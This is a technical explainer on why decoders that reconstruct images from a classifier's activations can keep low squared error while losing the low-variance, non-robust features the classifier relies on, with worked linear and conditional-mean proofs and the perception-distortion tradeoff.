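# Image features that classifiers use and pixel reconstruction leaves out

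## Pixel variance, reconstruction and non-robust features

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "truck". Each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the numbers of the layer before, and the last layer gives the label. People can't interpret the activations by reading them, so researchers look for ways to turn them into something they can inspect. One way is to use a decoder, a second network that takes the activations of a chosen layer and produces an image, called the decoded image.

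A decoded image can look right and closely match the original pixel by pixel, yet lack the pattern that the classifier's answer depended on. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a dog "dog", and the decoded image also shows a dog. The label may have depended on a faint pattern in the fur that changes each pixel value by a few units, rather than on what a person sees in the photograph. The decoder could drop that pattern with little visible change and only a small increase in the error score.

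Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained decoders to reconstruct a large set of photographs from a classifier's activations. They kept the classifier fixed and adjusted only the decoder to minimize the squared difference between its output and the photographs, a method that later work still follows. When many images produce the same activations, the output that minimizes this error is their average. An autoencoder's encoder is trained together with its decoder and so learns to keep whatever the decoder needs, whereas a classifier is trained only to predict labels, and nothing in that training rewards it for preserving the picture.

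Decoding is also attractive because a network that recognises objects ought to keep what matters for the task and drop the rest, and decoding could show what it keeps and what it drops. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, treat the closeness of the reconstruction as a direct measure of how much of the image the activations hold. In one network they describe, the activations contain 150,528 numbers, as many as the input image has pixel values, so the network need not lose information for lack of room. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, use decoding to find out what a single component of the activations represents, by strengthening or weakening the component, decoding the result and comparing the pictures. They argue that looking up the images that activate the component most strongly often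 leaves its meaning unclear, since properties such as texture and colour tend to occur in the same places.

### Squared error and PSNR

Squared error, or MSE, is the average squared difference between the pixel values of an image and those of its reconstruction. For an image x and a reconstruction x′ with N pixel values each,

MSE = (1/N) · Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Engineers often restate it in decibels as the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, where a higher figure means a closer match:

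PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(L² / MSE)

Here L is the range of the pixel values, 255 for ordinary 8-bit images. The conversion helps when the images being compared have different ranges. Otherwise it adds no information, as Wang and Bovik (2009) point out in *Mean Squared Error*.

A row of four pixels with the values 120, 124, 120, 124 forms a faint stripe. One reconstruction gives 122, 122, 122, 122, which erases the stripe. Every pixel is off by 2, so the MSE is 4 and the PSNR is about 42 decibels. Another reconstruction gives 130, 134, 130, 134, which keeps the stripe but makes every pixel too bright by 10, so the MSE is 100 and the PSNR is about 28 decibels. If only the stripe distinguished one class from another, the first reconstruction would be useless for telling them apart, despite its much better score.

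Wang and Bovik show the same limitation of the MSE with a photograph of Einstein. They add noise to one copy, blur another, compress a third and brighten a fourth, tuning each change so that the MSE is near 310. The copies differ enormously in quality. Shifting the picture slightly to one side, which a viewer hardly notices, gives an MSE of about 870. Geometrically, the MSE depends on how far the reconstruction lies from the original and ignores the direction. Wang and Bovik were concerned with human viewers, but a classifier is also sensitive to changes in particular directions of its own, and the MSE cannot reflect those either.

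### Variance, principal components and the power law

When a decoder drops a pattern, the resulting increase in squared error depends on how much that pattern varies from image to image. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) treats each image as one long list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels becomes a list of 3,072 numbers, or a single point in a space with 3,072 axes. A direction in this space is a combined change to the pixels that raises some values, lowers others and leaves the rest alone. The pixel variance along a direction measures how widely a dataset's images spread out along it.

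The covariance matrix contains everything needed to compute the variance along any direction. It has a row and a column for each pixel value. The entry for two pixels is the average product of their deviations from their own means, which is large when the two rise and fall together. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual pixels.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 100, and their covariance is 96 because neighbours in photographs are usually almost equal. Along the direction that raises both pixels together, their shared brightness, the variance is 100 + 96 = 196. Along the direction that raises one and lowers the other, it is 100 − 96 = 4. These two perpendicular directions are the principal components of the pair. A reconstruction that reproduces the brightness and ignores the difference accounts for 98% of the variance and has an MSE of 2, but it loses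 any information the difference carried about the label.

The procedure is the same with more pixels. The principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered from most to least variance. They are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues. The highest-variance components span the top subspace, and the lowest-variance ones span the bottom subspace. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) computed all 64 components for 8 by 8 pixel patches of natural scenes. The first few are broad, smooth gradations, and a reconstruction from those alone is blurry. Olshausen and Field add that noise with the right mixture of coarse and fine patterns yields components that look identical. Principal components depend only on how pairs of pixels vary together, so they don't capture the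 lines and edges that make a scene recognisable.

That mixture of coarse and fine follows a regular law. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, and the spatial frequency of a wave is the number of times it alternates across the picture. A tree trunk is mostly low frequency, its leaves mostly high. Rewriting an image as waves leaves squared error unchanged, as Wang and Bovik note, and the variance of an image is likewise the sum of the power in its waves. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, measured this power in six photographs of natural scenery from England and Greece and found that it falls off roughly as one over the square of the frequency:

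power(f) ≈ constant / f²

A wave with 128 cycles across the picture thus has about 1/16,000 of the power of a wave with a single cycle. But each doubling of frequency, or octave, quadruples the number of waves while cutting the power of each to a quarter, so every octave has about the same total power. The finest of the seven octaves between 1 and 128 cycles contains about three quarters of all the waves and, if the law holds exactly, about a seventh of the variance. A reconstruction can therefore omit any single fine pattern with negligible squared error, but not all the fine detail.

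Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, attribute the law to the way scenes divide into objects. Brightness changes slowly inside an object and jumps at its boundary, and this mixture appears at every scale. Six photographs are weak evidence for a general law, but it has held up on larger samples. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports nearly the same exponent for 12,000 image patches. The exponent varies between images. According to *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024), the exponent for amplitude, the square root of power, ranges from 0.8 to 1.5 and is most often near 1.2. The exponent for power is twice as large, so it ranges from 1.6 to 3, and where it exceeds 2 the fine octaves hold less variance than the coarse ones. Field names a field of grass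 and the night sky as scenes that don't follow the law.

The power law also holds approximately for principal components, because those of a large collection of photographs are close to waves. Ghandikota uses this form of the law in *The 'Ill-Posed' Reconstruction Gap of Masked Autoencoders*, where the variance of the k-th component falls as a power of k. For an exact 1/f² spectrum, the variance falls roughly as 1/k, since the number of waves below a frequency f grows as f².

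### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Labels have not entered yet. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, bring them in with a set of definitions for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a single number; a measure of how furry the image is would count as one. They scale every feature to have mean zero and variance one over the dataset. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, that is, if for some ρ above zero

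E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E stands for the average over images and their labels. Now let an opponent alter each image by a small change δ from a permitted set Δ, always choosing the change that does the most damage. The feature is robust if the correlation survives, so that for some γ above zero

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful feature is non-robust if the opponent can push this average below zero. On average, such a feature indicates the correct label on ordinary images but the wrong one on altered images. The change δ is called an adversarial perturbation, and Δ usually contains every change up to some length ε, so whether a feature is non-robust depends on ε. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the same definitions for any number of classes, replacing the ±1 label with a vector that marks the correct class.

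In this framework, a classifier computes a weighted sum of its features and predicts the label from the sign of that sum. Ordinary training rewards features for correlating with the label and doesn't penalise them if that correlation is easy to reverse. Classifiers can learn to label ordinary images from non-robust features alone.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, works out what the definition means for linear features, which add up the pixel values with fixed weights. For a feature that measures position along one principal component, with standard deviation σ, the result is short:

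correlation under attack = ordinary correlation − ε/σ

The opponent does the most damage by pushing the image straight along the component, and a push of length ε has a larger effect when the images vary less along it. In the two-pixel example, the standard deviations are 14 for brightness and 2 for the difference. Suppose both correlate with the label at 0.4 and the budget ε is 1. The push lowers the correlation to about 0.33 for brightness and to −0.1 for the difference, so the difference is non-robust.

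Ilyas and colleagues reach a related conclusion from a model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud of points and the two clouds have the same shape. The best classifier divides the gap between the classes along each principal component by the variance there. With the figures above, a gap of a given size counts 49 times as much along the difference as along brightness. A classifier that relies on low-variance directions uses its data well, but that reliance makes it vulnerable to an attacker whose changes are limited by plain pixel distance.

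Goh shows that a blend of a robust, useful feature and a non-robust, useless one can meet the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though the useful part of the blend is robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept this point but maintain that their experiments rule out such blends as the explanation of their results.

### Four properties that often go together

"Low variance", "fine detail", "non-robust" and "imperceptible" describe separate properties, which don't all apply to the same kind of thing. Writers on this subject easily confuse them.

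| Property | What has it | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Low variance | A direction in pixel space, for a given dataset | How little the images differ along it |
| High spatial frequency | A pattern | How often it alternates across the image |
| Easily reversed | A feature, for given labels and a given budget | Whether a small chosen change turns its correlation around |
| Invisible to people | A pattern in a particular image, for a given viewer | Whether the viewer notices its absence |

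The power law links coarse patterns to high pixel variance, but only on average and only for photographs of ordinary scenes. In a collection of close-ups of lawns, fine patterns would hold much of the variance. In a catalogue of products on white backgrounds, a broad patch in the corner of the frame is coarse but hardly varies from image to image.

In Goh's formula, low variance makes a feature's correlation easier to reverse, but this link is also loose because the ordinary correlation matters too. With ε still at 1, a feature based on the low-variance difference is robust if its ordinary correlation is 0.9, since the correlation under attack is still 0.4. A feature based on the high-variance brightness falls just below zero under attack if its ordinary correlation is only 0.05.

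Features that measure texture can be robust. Texture is the local surface pattern of an object or region, as opposed to its outline, and because much of it is fine-grained, it is the most likely to be mistaken for something fragile or invisible. A zebra's stripes are texture, and anyone can see them. If they alternate between pixel values of 40 and 200, flattening them means changing every pixel by 80, compared with 2 for the faint stripe in the earlier example.

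Conversely, a feature may be non-robust even though it responds to something plainly visible. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) distinguish the feature, which is a function the network computes, from the pattern in the image to which it responds. They suggest that a tiny change to an image may disrupt a network's response to small, visible and highly predictive parts, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A perturbation that looks like meaningless noise may exploit a pattern that is part of the animal, so they reject the inference by Ilyas and colleagues that non-robust features are incomprehensible to humans because they are brittle.

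The visibility of a pixel error also depends on its surroundings, so an error of a few units can be obvious in a clear sky but invisible in fur. When Wang and Bovik added noise of equal strength across a whole photograph, it was very noticeable on the smooth skin of a face but nearly disappeared in patterned areas.

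## Proofs for the linear case: why a small error can hide the loss of the class signal

In a linear reconstruction, the encoder computes each number in its code as a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the decoder computes each pixel value as a weighted sum of those numbers. Researchers use nonlinear decoders, but in the linear case an exact formula gives how much each lost direction adds to the error.

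### The error as a sum over principal components

Subtract the average image from every image in a dataset. Each image is then a sum of its positions along the principal components:

x = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_N v_N

Here N is the number of pixel values, v_k is the k-th component and z_k is the image's position along it. Over the dataset, z_k has mean zero and variance σ_k², and positions along different components are uncorrelated.

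Suppose the reconstruction keeps the part of the image that lies in some K-dimensional subspace and discards the perpendicular rest. Let α_k be the cosine of the angle between v_k and the subspace, which is 1 if the component lies inside it and 0 if the component is perpendicular to it. The cross terms average to zero because the positions are uncorrelated, so the total squared error, averaged over images, is

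error = Σ σ_k² (1 − α_k²)

This is N times the MSE. Each component contributes in proportion to its variance, and dropping component k entirely adds exactly σ_k² to the error. Keeping the K components with the largest variances, as principal component analysis (PCA) does, gives the smallest error possible with K dimensions. If the variance of the k-th component falls as 1/k, dropping the thousandth component adds a thousandth as much error as dropping the first. Ghandikota calls such low-variance directions "almost free".

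### A two-number example

Suppose each image consists of two numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first number has variance 1 and is unrelated to the label. The second is 0.1y plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, so its variance is 0.01 + 0.0004 = 0.0104. The two numbers are uncorrelated, so they are the principal components.

| Number kept | Share of variance | Total squared error | Best possible accuracy |
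|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | 0.0104 | 50% |
| Second | 1% | 1 | 99.99997% |

Keeping the second number instead of the first multiplies the reconstruction error by about 96, but it raises classification accuracy from chance to nearly perfect, because the two class means are ten standard deviations of the noise apart.

An encoder can also mix the two numbers by storing only their sum. Projecting back gives an error of 0.505, as the formula predicts, but a better linear decoder assigns 99% of the sum to the first number and 1% to the second, for an error of 0.021. Ghandikota describes projection as the optimal linear decoder, which is true only if the subspace is spanned by principal components. For codes that mix components, the formula can greatly overstate the error of the best decoder. The better decoder still loses the class signal, because its estimate of the second number is 1% of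 a sum that mostly reflects the first.

The share of variance kept can be as close to 100% as one likes. Dividing the second number by 1,000, signal and noise together, leaves classification exactly as easy, but the first number then accounts for more than 99.9999% of the variance. *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis* (Tembine, 2026) proves a general version. If the positions along the components are independent of one another, and the label depends only on components that PCA discards, then the label is independent of everything PCA keeps, so the best classifier on the kept part gives the same answer for every input. The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, which Tembine describes as the worst case.

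Statisticians have known the underlying fact for decades, although Tembine presents the failure as previously unrecognised. Chang (1983), in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture*, studied data drawn from two normal distributions and derived the distance between the two groups for any given subset of the principal components. The components with the largest variances need not separate the groups best. In one of Chang's generated datasets, the components with the largest and the smallest variances contain the information that separates the groups.

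The second number is also a non-robust feature if the opponent may change an image by 0.2. That change is only a fifth of the first number's standard deviation, but it is enough to move an image from the mean of its own class to the mean of the other. By Goh's formula, an attack of this size reverses the second number's correlation with the label, from 0.98 to −0.98.

That result depends on measuring the attack by plain distance. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) define usefulness and robustness for linear classifiers in a model where the opponent may be able to move the input farther in some directions than in others. If the opponent could move each number by only a tenth of its own standard deviation, the correlation of the second number would still be 0.88 under attack.

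### Why linear classifiers put large weights on low-variance directions

A classifier can make up for the small size of a pattern by giving it a large weight, but squared error has no such adjustment. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, work this out for a classifier that takes the sign of

g(x) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_N z_N + b

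The term for component k typically has size |w_k|σ_k, so two components have the same influence on the answer only if their weights are inversely proportional to their standard deviations. In the two-number example, a weight of 10 on the second number makes the class averages of g +1 and −1.

In the model by Ilyas and colleagues, the weights are inversely proportional to the variance instead, but the components being compared have equal class gaps in pixel units. If each component separates the classes by the same number of standard deviations, the gaps are proportional to the standard deviations, and the two rules agree.

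Bhagoji and colleagues checked the prediction on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with a linear support vector machine. Training this classifier also penalises large weights, so it uses a low-variance component only if the gain in classification outweighs the penalty. Many components with very low variance still had large weights, and the weights tended to fall as the variance rose. The first component, which had the highest variance, was an exception. It had the largest weight because it lies close to the line between the class means.

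An attack that changes the input as little as possible also falls mostly on the heavily weighted components. The smallest change that brings g to zero runs along the list of weights w and has length |g(x)|/‖w‖, which is 1/10 = 0.1 for a typical image in the two-number example. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore removed the low-variance components before training. Attackers then needed changes up to five times as large, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by only about 0.5 to 2 percent in most cases, on the digits and on motion data from smartphones. On these data, the low-variance components made the classifier fragile but, unlike in the two-number example, added little to its accuracy.

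### One code for two tasks

A natural way to compare reconstruction with classification is to make them share a code. Balestriero and LeCun do this with a joint loss:

L = ‖WᵀVᵀX − Y‖² + λ‖ZᵀVᵀX − X‖²

Each column of the matrix X is an image, and the matching column of Y is its label, with a 1 in the row of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. V turns each image into a code of K numbers, W predicts the label from the code, and Z rebuilds the image from it. The first term is the error in the predicted labels, the second is the error in the rebuilt pixels, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

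Once V is fixed, finding the best W and Z is ordinary least squares. Substituting them back leaves a problem in V alone, which Balestriero and LeCun's Theorem 1 solves in closed form. The columns of the best V are the K solutions with the largest μ of

X (YᵀY + λXᵀX) Xᵀ v = μ XXᵀ v

up to an invertible mixing of the code. The bracket contains two tables with a row and a column for each image. An entry of YᵀY is 1 if two images share a class and 0 if they don't. An entry of XᵀX is large if two images have similar pixel values. The best code is the one that best reproduces a blend of the two tables, with λ as the mixing proportion.

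As λ falls to zero, the solution becomes the ordinary least-squares classifier if the code has at least as many numbers as there are classes. As λ grows without limit, the solution becomes PCA, and the labels no longer affect the code.

The two-number example shows the change between these limits. Here the target is y itself, both errors are averaged over images, and the code is limited to one number. Keeping the first number gives a label error of 1 and a pixel error of 0.0104, for a loss of 1 + 0.0104λ. Keeping the second gives a label error of about 0.04 and a pixel error of 1, for a loss of about 0.04 + λ. By Theorem 1, no mixture of the two numbers has a lower loss than the better of these two codes. The best code is therefore the second number when λ is below about 0.97 and the first number when λ is above it. A code of two numbers can keep both, so the two goals do not conflict at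 any λ.

Balestriero and LeCun also prove when the conflict disappears for a code of a given size. The best code is the same for every λ only if the K leading directions of the pixel table and the K leading directions of the class table span the same space. They report that real datasets never meet this condition, so they replace it with a graded measure. Let u_j be the list of all the images' positions along principal component j, rescaled to length 1. In the form that their proof uses, the measure is

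alignment(k) = Σ_{j ≤ k} ‖Y u_j‖² / Σ_{all j} ‖Y u_j‖²

This is the share of the linearly predictable label signal that lies in the top k components. It rises with k and reaches 1 when all components are included. In the two-number example, it is 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2. The formula in the main text of the paper uses YᵀY instead of Y, which makes no difference when all classes have the same number of images.

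Computing the measure on seven datasets, Balestriero and LeCun found that three things lower it:

- **Backgrounds.** For images without a background, alignment is already high when the code has about 20% as many numbers as the image. Variation in the background takes up top components without helping to identify the object.
- **More classes.** CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes instead of ten. Its alignment is lower, especially for short codes, because separating more classes takes more directions.
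- **Higher resolution.** On TinyImageNet, which has larger photographs, alignment grows only in proportion to the length of the code and is complete only when the code is as long as the image. The pictures are also more varied, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resolution.

Growth in proportion to length means that the label signal is spread almost evenly over the components. Ghandikota models the label signal in component k as proportional to k^β and attributes an estimate of β ≈ 0.2 for TinyImageNet to Balestriero and LeCun. With that estimate, the lowest-variance half of the components holds about 56% of the label signal. If the variance of the k-th component falls as 1/k, the same half holds only about 7% of the pixel variance. More than half of the linear label signal therefore lies where losing it adds little to the error, although the signal isn't concentrated in the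 low-variance directions.

The measure covers only what a linear classifier can predict from pixels, which on photographs is a small part of what a neural network can predict. Balestriero and LeCun extend the analysis to high-capacity nonlinear encoders, where the linear analysis remains valid throughout training if the decoder is linear, and otherwise only at the start. They also tested the idea directly by training networks on images restricted to the top or bottom subspace. On photographs, the networks trained on the bottom subspace were more accurate.

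Changing the reconstruction task can change which directions the code keeps. A denoising autoencoder, for example, rebuilds an image from a corrupted copy. Balestriero and LeCun prove that in the linear case, adding equal Gaussian noise to every pixel does not change the resulting classifier. With noise of variance s, the encoder ranks the components by σ_k⁴/(σ_k² + s), which gives the same order as σ_k². Hiding random patches can change the order. Hiding patches raised alignment on CIFAR-100 but lowered it on images of handwritten Arabic digits, except when the patches were single pixels.

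Adding noise only to the irrelevant directions also changes the order. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) solve a linear model in which some components are important and the rest are irrelevant. With no added noise and unlimited data, reconstruction keeps the important components only if every irrelevant component has less variance than the weakest important one. The two-number example fails this condition if the second number is the important feature. For a one-number code to keep the second number, training would have to add noise to the first number with a standard deviation almost ten times that number's own.

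Van Assel and colleagues compare this with joint embedding, a method that trains an encoder to give similar codes to two altered versions of the same image, with no decoder. If the only alterations are noise along the irrelevant components, any amount of noise is enough for the encoder to learn to ignore those components in the limit of unlimited data. Supervised training learns to ignore them without any alterations, given enough labelled examples. But when the irrelevant components are weak, reconstruction needs less carefully chosen alterations than joint embedding does. Whether reconstruction loses the class signal therefore depends on how strong the signal is relative to everything else in the images.

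### Why gradient descent fits low-variance directions last

A code may have room for every direction and still lack some of them because training stopped too early. Gradient descent reduces the error by repeatedly adjusting each weight in proportion to how much the adjustment would help. Suppose a model reconstructs the position z along one component as wz, with w starting at 0 and the correct value being 1. The error along that component is σ²(1 − w)², and its slope with respect to w is −2σ²(1 − w). One step of size η therefore changes the remaining gap to

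1 − w_new = (1 − 2ησ²)(1 − w)

After t steps the gap is (1 − 2ησ²)^t, or approximately e^(−2ησ²t) for small steps. The number of steps needed to close a given fraction of the gap is inversely proportional to the variance, so a direction with a hundredth of the variance takes about a hundred times as many steps. Images hardly differ along such a direction, so reconstructing it wrongly adds little error, and each step corrects it only slightly.

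In the two-number example with η = 0.01, closing 99% of the gap takes 228 steps for the first number and about 22,000 for the second. After 228 steps the total error has fallen by 99%, so someone watching the error curve might stop training there. But the weight on the second number is still below 0.05, so the class signal in the reconstruction is less than a twentieth of its true size. A classifier trained on these reconstructions could compensate with a larger weight, but one trained on the original images would receive a much weaker signal than it was trained on.

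The same law applies to networks with several linear layers. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* showed in 2013 that the time these networks take to learn each pattern is inversely proportional to the strength of the correlation between input and output. In reconstruction the output should equal the input, so this strength is the pattern's variance. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias*, derive a similar result for diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. In their linear model, a component with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long to reach its correct variance in the generated images.

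Nonlinear networks follow the law less closely. Wang and Pehlevan trained a fully connected network on small photographs of faces. For components whose variance had to increase during training, the learning time grew roughly as the inverse square root of the variance, so a component with a hundredth of the variance would need about nine times as many steps instead of a hundred. In a wide convolutional network, the kind image generators commonly use, these components rose together, with essentially no ordering. Narrow convolutional networks still learned in order. Wang and Pehlevan suggest that small filters link neighbouring pixels, so many wave patterns improve at once.

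Balestriero and LeCun observed that nonlinear autoencoders, including convolutional ones, learn the top subspace first. They describe learning the bottom subspace as exponentially slower, because they take the variances in natural images to decay exponentially. The delay is milder under a power law. If variance falls as 1/k, learning time grows in proportion to k, so the thousandth component takes about a thousand times as long as the first.

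### When the class signal survives

These proofs do not show that the class signal in real images lies in low-variance directions, which has to be tested by experiment. The algebra also works with the label attached to the first number, and PCA then keeps the class signal and discards only noise. The first component of MNIST comes close to this case. *Maximum Margin Principal Components* (2017) notes that PCA often works very well as a preparation for classification, although it is trivial to construct cases where it fails.

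A longer code doesn't have to lose anything either. Balestriero and LeCun point out that an encoder with enough capacity can hold both the top subspace and the directions useful for classification, though the capacity needed grows with image resolution and background complexity. A reconstruction with zero error is identical to the original, so it contains every pattern the classifier could use.

A small but nonzero error gives a partial guarantee. The error along one component can't exceed the total error, so a component with variance σ² keeps at least a fraction 1 − error/σ² of its variance. In the two-number example, a total error of 0.001 guarantees that the reconstruction keeps at least 90% of the second number's variance. An error of 0.0104 guarantees nothing about the second number, though both errors are about 1% of the total variance or less. To be sure the class signal isn't lost,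 we need an error that is small compared with the signal's variance, and we can calculate that variance only after finding where the signal lies.

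## Proofs for ambiguous activations: why the best decoder averages detail away

In the linear examples, the class signal disappeared because the code was too small to hold it or because training stopped too early. Even a decoder with unlimited capacity and training data can lose it, because the output that minimizes squared error is the average of all the images that fit the activations.

### The conditional mean

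Let φ stand for the activations and f(φ) for the decoded image. Training adjusts the decoder to minimize

E ‖x − f(φ)‖²

An unrestricted decoder can choose its output separately for each value of φ, so it is enough to consider one value. Let m be the average of all the images with those activations, each weighted by how often it occurs. For any output c,

E[ ‖x − c‖² | φ ] = E[ ‖x − m‖² | φ ] + ‖m − c‖²

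The cross term is zero because the images' deviations from m average to zero. The first term on the right does not depend on the output c, and the second is zero only if c = m. The best output is therefore the conditional mean, m = E[x | φ], which Dosovitskiy and Brox call the expected pre-image. The first term is the variance of the images around m, and no decoder can have a lower error than this.

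Dosovitskiy and Brox showed what this averaging looks like in an experiment with hand-designed features that summarise the edges in a picture. They computed the features from greyscale copies of photographs but trained the decoder to output the colour originals. The decoder often coloured sky, grass and trees correctly, although the features contained no colour, because it had learned from its training photographs that grass, for example, is usually green. A decoded image can therefore show something that is absent from the features. Where many colours were plausible, as with people, the decoder left some areas grey.

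### Stripes in an unknown position

The reverse can also happen. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and every image is mid-grey (0.5) with faint stripes, so that the brightness rises and falls smoothly between 0.45 and 0.55. The only difference between the two classes is that the stripes are vertical in one and horizontal in the other. The stripes can start anywhere. The classifier's activations contain the orientation but not the starting position, which has no bearing on the label.

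Over all starting positions, each pixel is above 0.5 as often as below it, and by the same amounts. The vertically striped images therefore average to flat grey, and so do the horizontally striped ones. The best decoder outputs the same grey square for both classes. Its mean squared error is the variance of a wave of amplitude 0.05, which is 0.05²/2 = 0.00125, or a PSNR of about 29 decibels.

A different decoder could draw stripes of the correct orientation in a random position. By the formula above, its error is 0.00125 plus the squared distance of its output from grey, which is also 0.00125. The total is 0.0025, or about 26 decibels. The decoder that outputs grey therefore has a lower squared error, even though it erases the orientation, the only cue the classifier used.

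| Decoder's output | MSE | PSNR | Best possible accuracy on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | 0.00125 | 29.0 dB | 50% |
| Correct orientation, random position, a fifth of the contrast | 0.0013 | 28.9 dB | 100% |
| Correct orientation, random position, full contrast | 0.0025 | 26.0 dB | 100% |
| Random orientation, random position, full contrast | 0.0025 | 26.0 dB | 50% |

Restoring the orientation can add very little error. Stripes with a fifth of the original contrast add only a twenty-fifth as much error as full-contrast stripes, and a classifier trained on such outputs could still identify the orientation perfectly, though the original classifier might not respond to stripes that faint. The last two rows have the same error, and both consist of images that could have come from the dataset, but only one preserves the class.

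Dosovitskiy and Brox say that the conditional mean shows the image properties that one can confidently infer from the activations. That is true of the value of each pixel, but not of properties such as orientation. Here the activations determine the orientation, but the decoded image doesn't show it. Someone who looked only at the grey squares might conclude that the classifier ignores stripes.

If the activations also contained the starting position, only one image would fit them. The conditional mean would be that image, so an ideal decoder would reproduce the stripes exactly. Missing stripes would then point to a decoder with too little capacity or training.

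The activations may also fix the position of the stripes only partly, for example to within one pixel either way. If the stripes repeat every 4 pixels, averaging over that range leaves about 64% of their amplitude. If they repeat every 40 pixels, it leaves more than 99%. Uncertainty about position therefore removes fine detail first. This would happen even if fine patterns had as much pixel variance as coarse ones, though in photographs they tend to have less.

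### The price of a realistic output

Flat grey is the most accurate output in the stripe example, but no image in the dataset looks like it. Blau and Michaeli (2017) studied this conflict in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* for image restoration, where an algorithm receives a degraded version Y of an original image X and produces an output X̂. Their analysis also applies to a decoder if Y stands for the activations. They assume that Y does not determine X, and that the output depends on X only through Y.

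They measure distortion, the average difference between an output and its original, separately from perceptual quality. For perceptual quality they compare the distribution of outputs as a whole with the distribution of real images, so an output can score well without resembling its own original. The definition comes from tests in which people try to tell real images from generated ones. The best possible success rate in such a test is

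½ + ½ · d_TV(p_X, p_X̂)

where d_TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. An observer who knew the striped dataset would spot the grey squares every time.

Let P(D) be the smallest achievable distance between the two distributions when distortion is at most D. Blau and Michaeli prove that P(D) never rises as D grows, whatever the measure of distortion, because a looser limit still allows every earlier output. They also prove that P(D) is convex for most common distances between distributions. The tradeoff is therefore steepest where distortion is lowest, and an algorithm near that minimum must give up a lot of realism for a small further gain in accuracy.

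Blau and Michaeli also bound how much perfect realism must increase the squared error. An algorithm that draws its output at random from the images compatible with Y, in proportion to their probability, is perfectly realistic and has exactly twice the minimum error. Perfect realism therefore never requires more than doubling the minimum error, an increase of 3 decibels. They also compared 16 algorithms that enlarge photographs. The most realistic ones had almost √2 times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate, or nearly twice the squared error.

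Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, derived the exact curve for squared error. They measure the distance between distributions by how far, in the root-mean-square sense, one would have to move the images of one distribution to turn it into the other. If D\* is the error of the conditional mean and P\* is its distance from the real images, the smallest error at distance P is

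D(P) = D\* + (P\* − P)²

for P up to P\*, and D\* beyond that. Blending the conditional mean with an optimal realistic output, pixel by pixel, gives every point on the curve. The faint stripes in the table are such a blend, with four parts grey to one part full-contrast stripes. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) uses the same formula to describe image restoration. The stripes reach the full factor of two because nothing about their position is recoverable. In most practical cases, Freirich and colleagues argue, some other realistic output has a lower error than a random draw.

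They also show that one can always construct an optimal realistic output from the conditional mean alone. In the stripe example, the decoder starts from a grey square and draws stripes of random orientation, as in the last row of the table. No perfectly realistic decoder has a lower squared error, but this one's output matches the correct class only half the time, so a realistic output can still lose the class signal.

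### Adding classification error

Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, added classification as a third criterion. They consider two classes with known frequencies and treat images as discrete random variables. With a limit D on distortion and a limit P on the distance between distributions, they ask for the lowest achievable classification error:

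C(D, P) = min ε(X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D and d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

Here Δ is any measure of the difference between two images, and the minimum is over all ways of producing X̂ from Y. In one version, ε is the error rate of a classifier chosen in advance, such as one trained on the original images. In the other, ε is the error rate of the best possible classifier for the decoder's outputs, so this classifier changes with the decoder.

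In both versions, loosening either limit never raises the lowest error, for the same reason as before. With a fixed classifier, the function is also convex if d is convex. The proof mixes two decoders by tossing a coin for each image to decide which to use. The mixture's classification error and distortion are the averages of the two decoders' figures, and its distance from the real images is at most the average. This argument fails with the best classifier, because a single classifier has to handle both decoders' outputs and may do worse on the mixture than two specialised classifiers would on average. Liu and colleagues do not prove convexity in that version and suspect that it does not hold.

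The paper describes these theorems as proof that distortion, departure from realism and classification error cannot all be at their minimum together. The theorems prove less than that, because a function that never rises may be flat. For example, if the activations determine the image, the decoder can return the original, with no distortion and perfect realism. The best classifier's error is then also as low as possible. A fixed classifier's error is as low as possible only if no other classifier does better on the originals.

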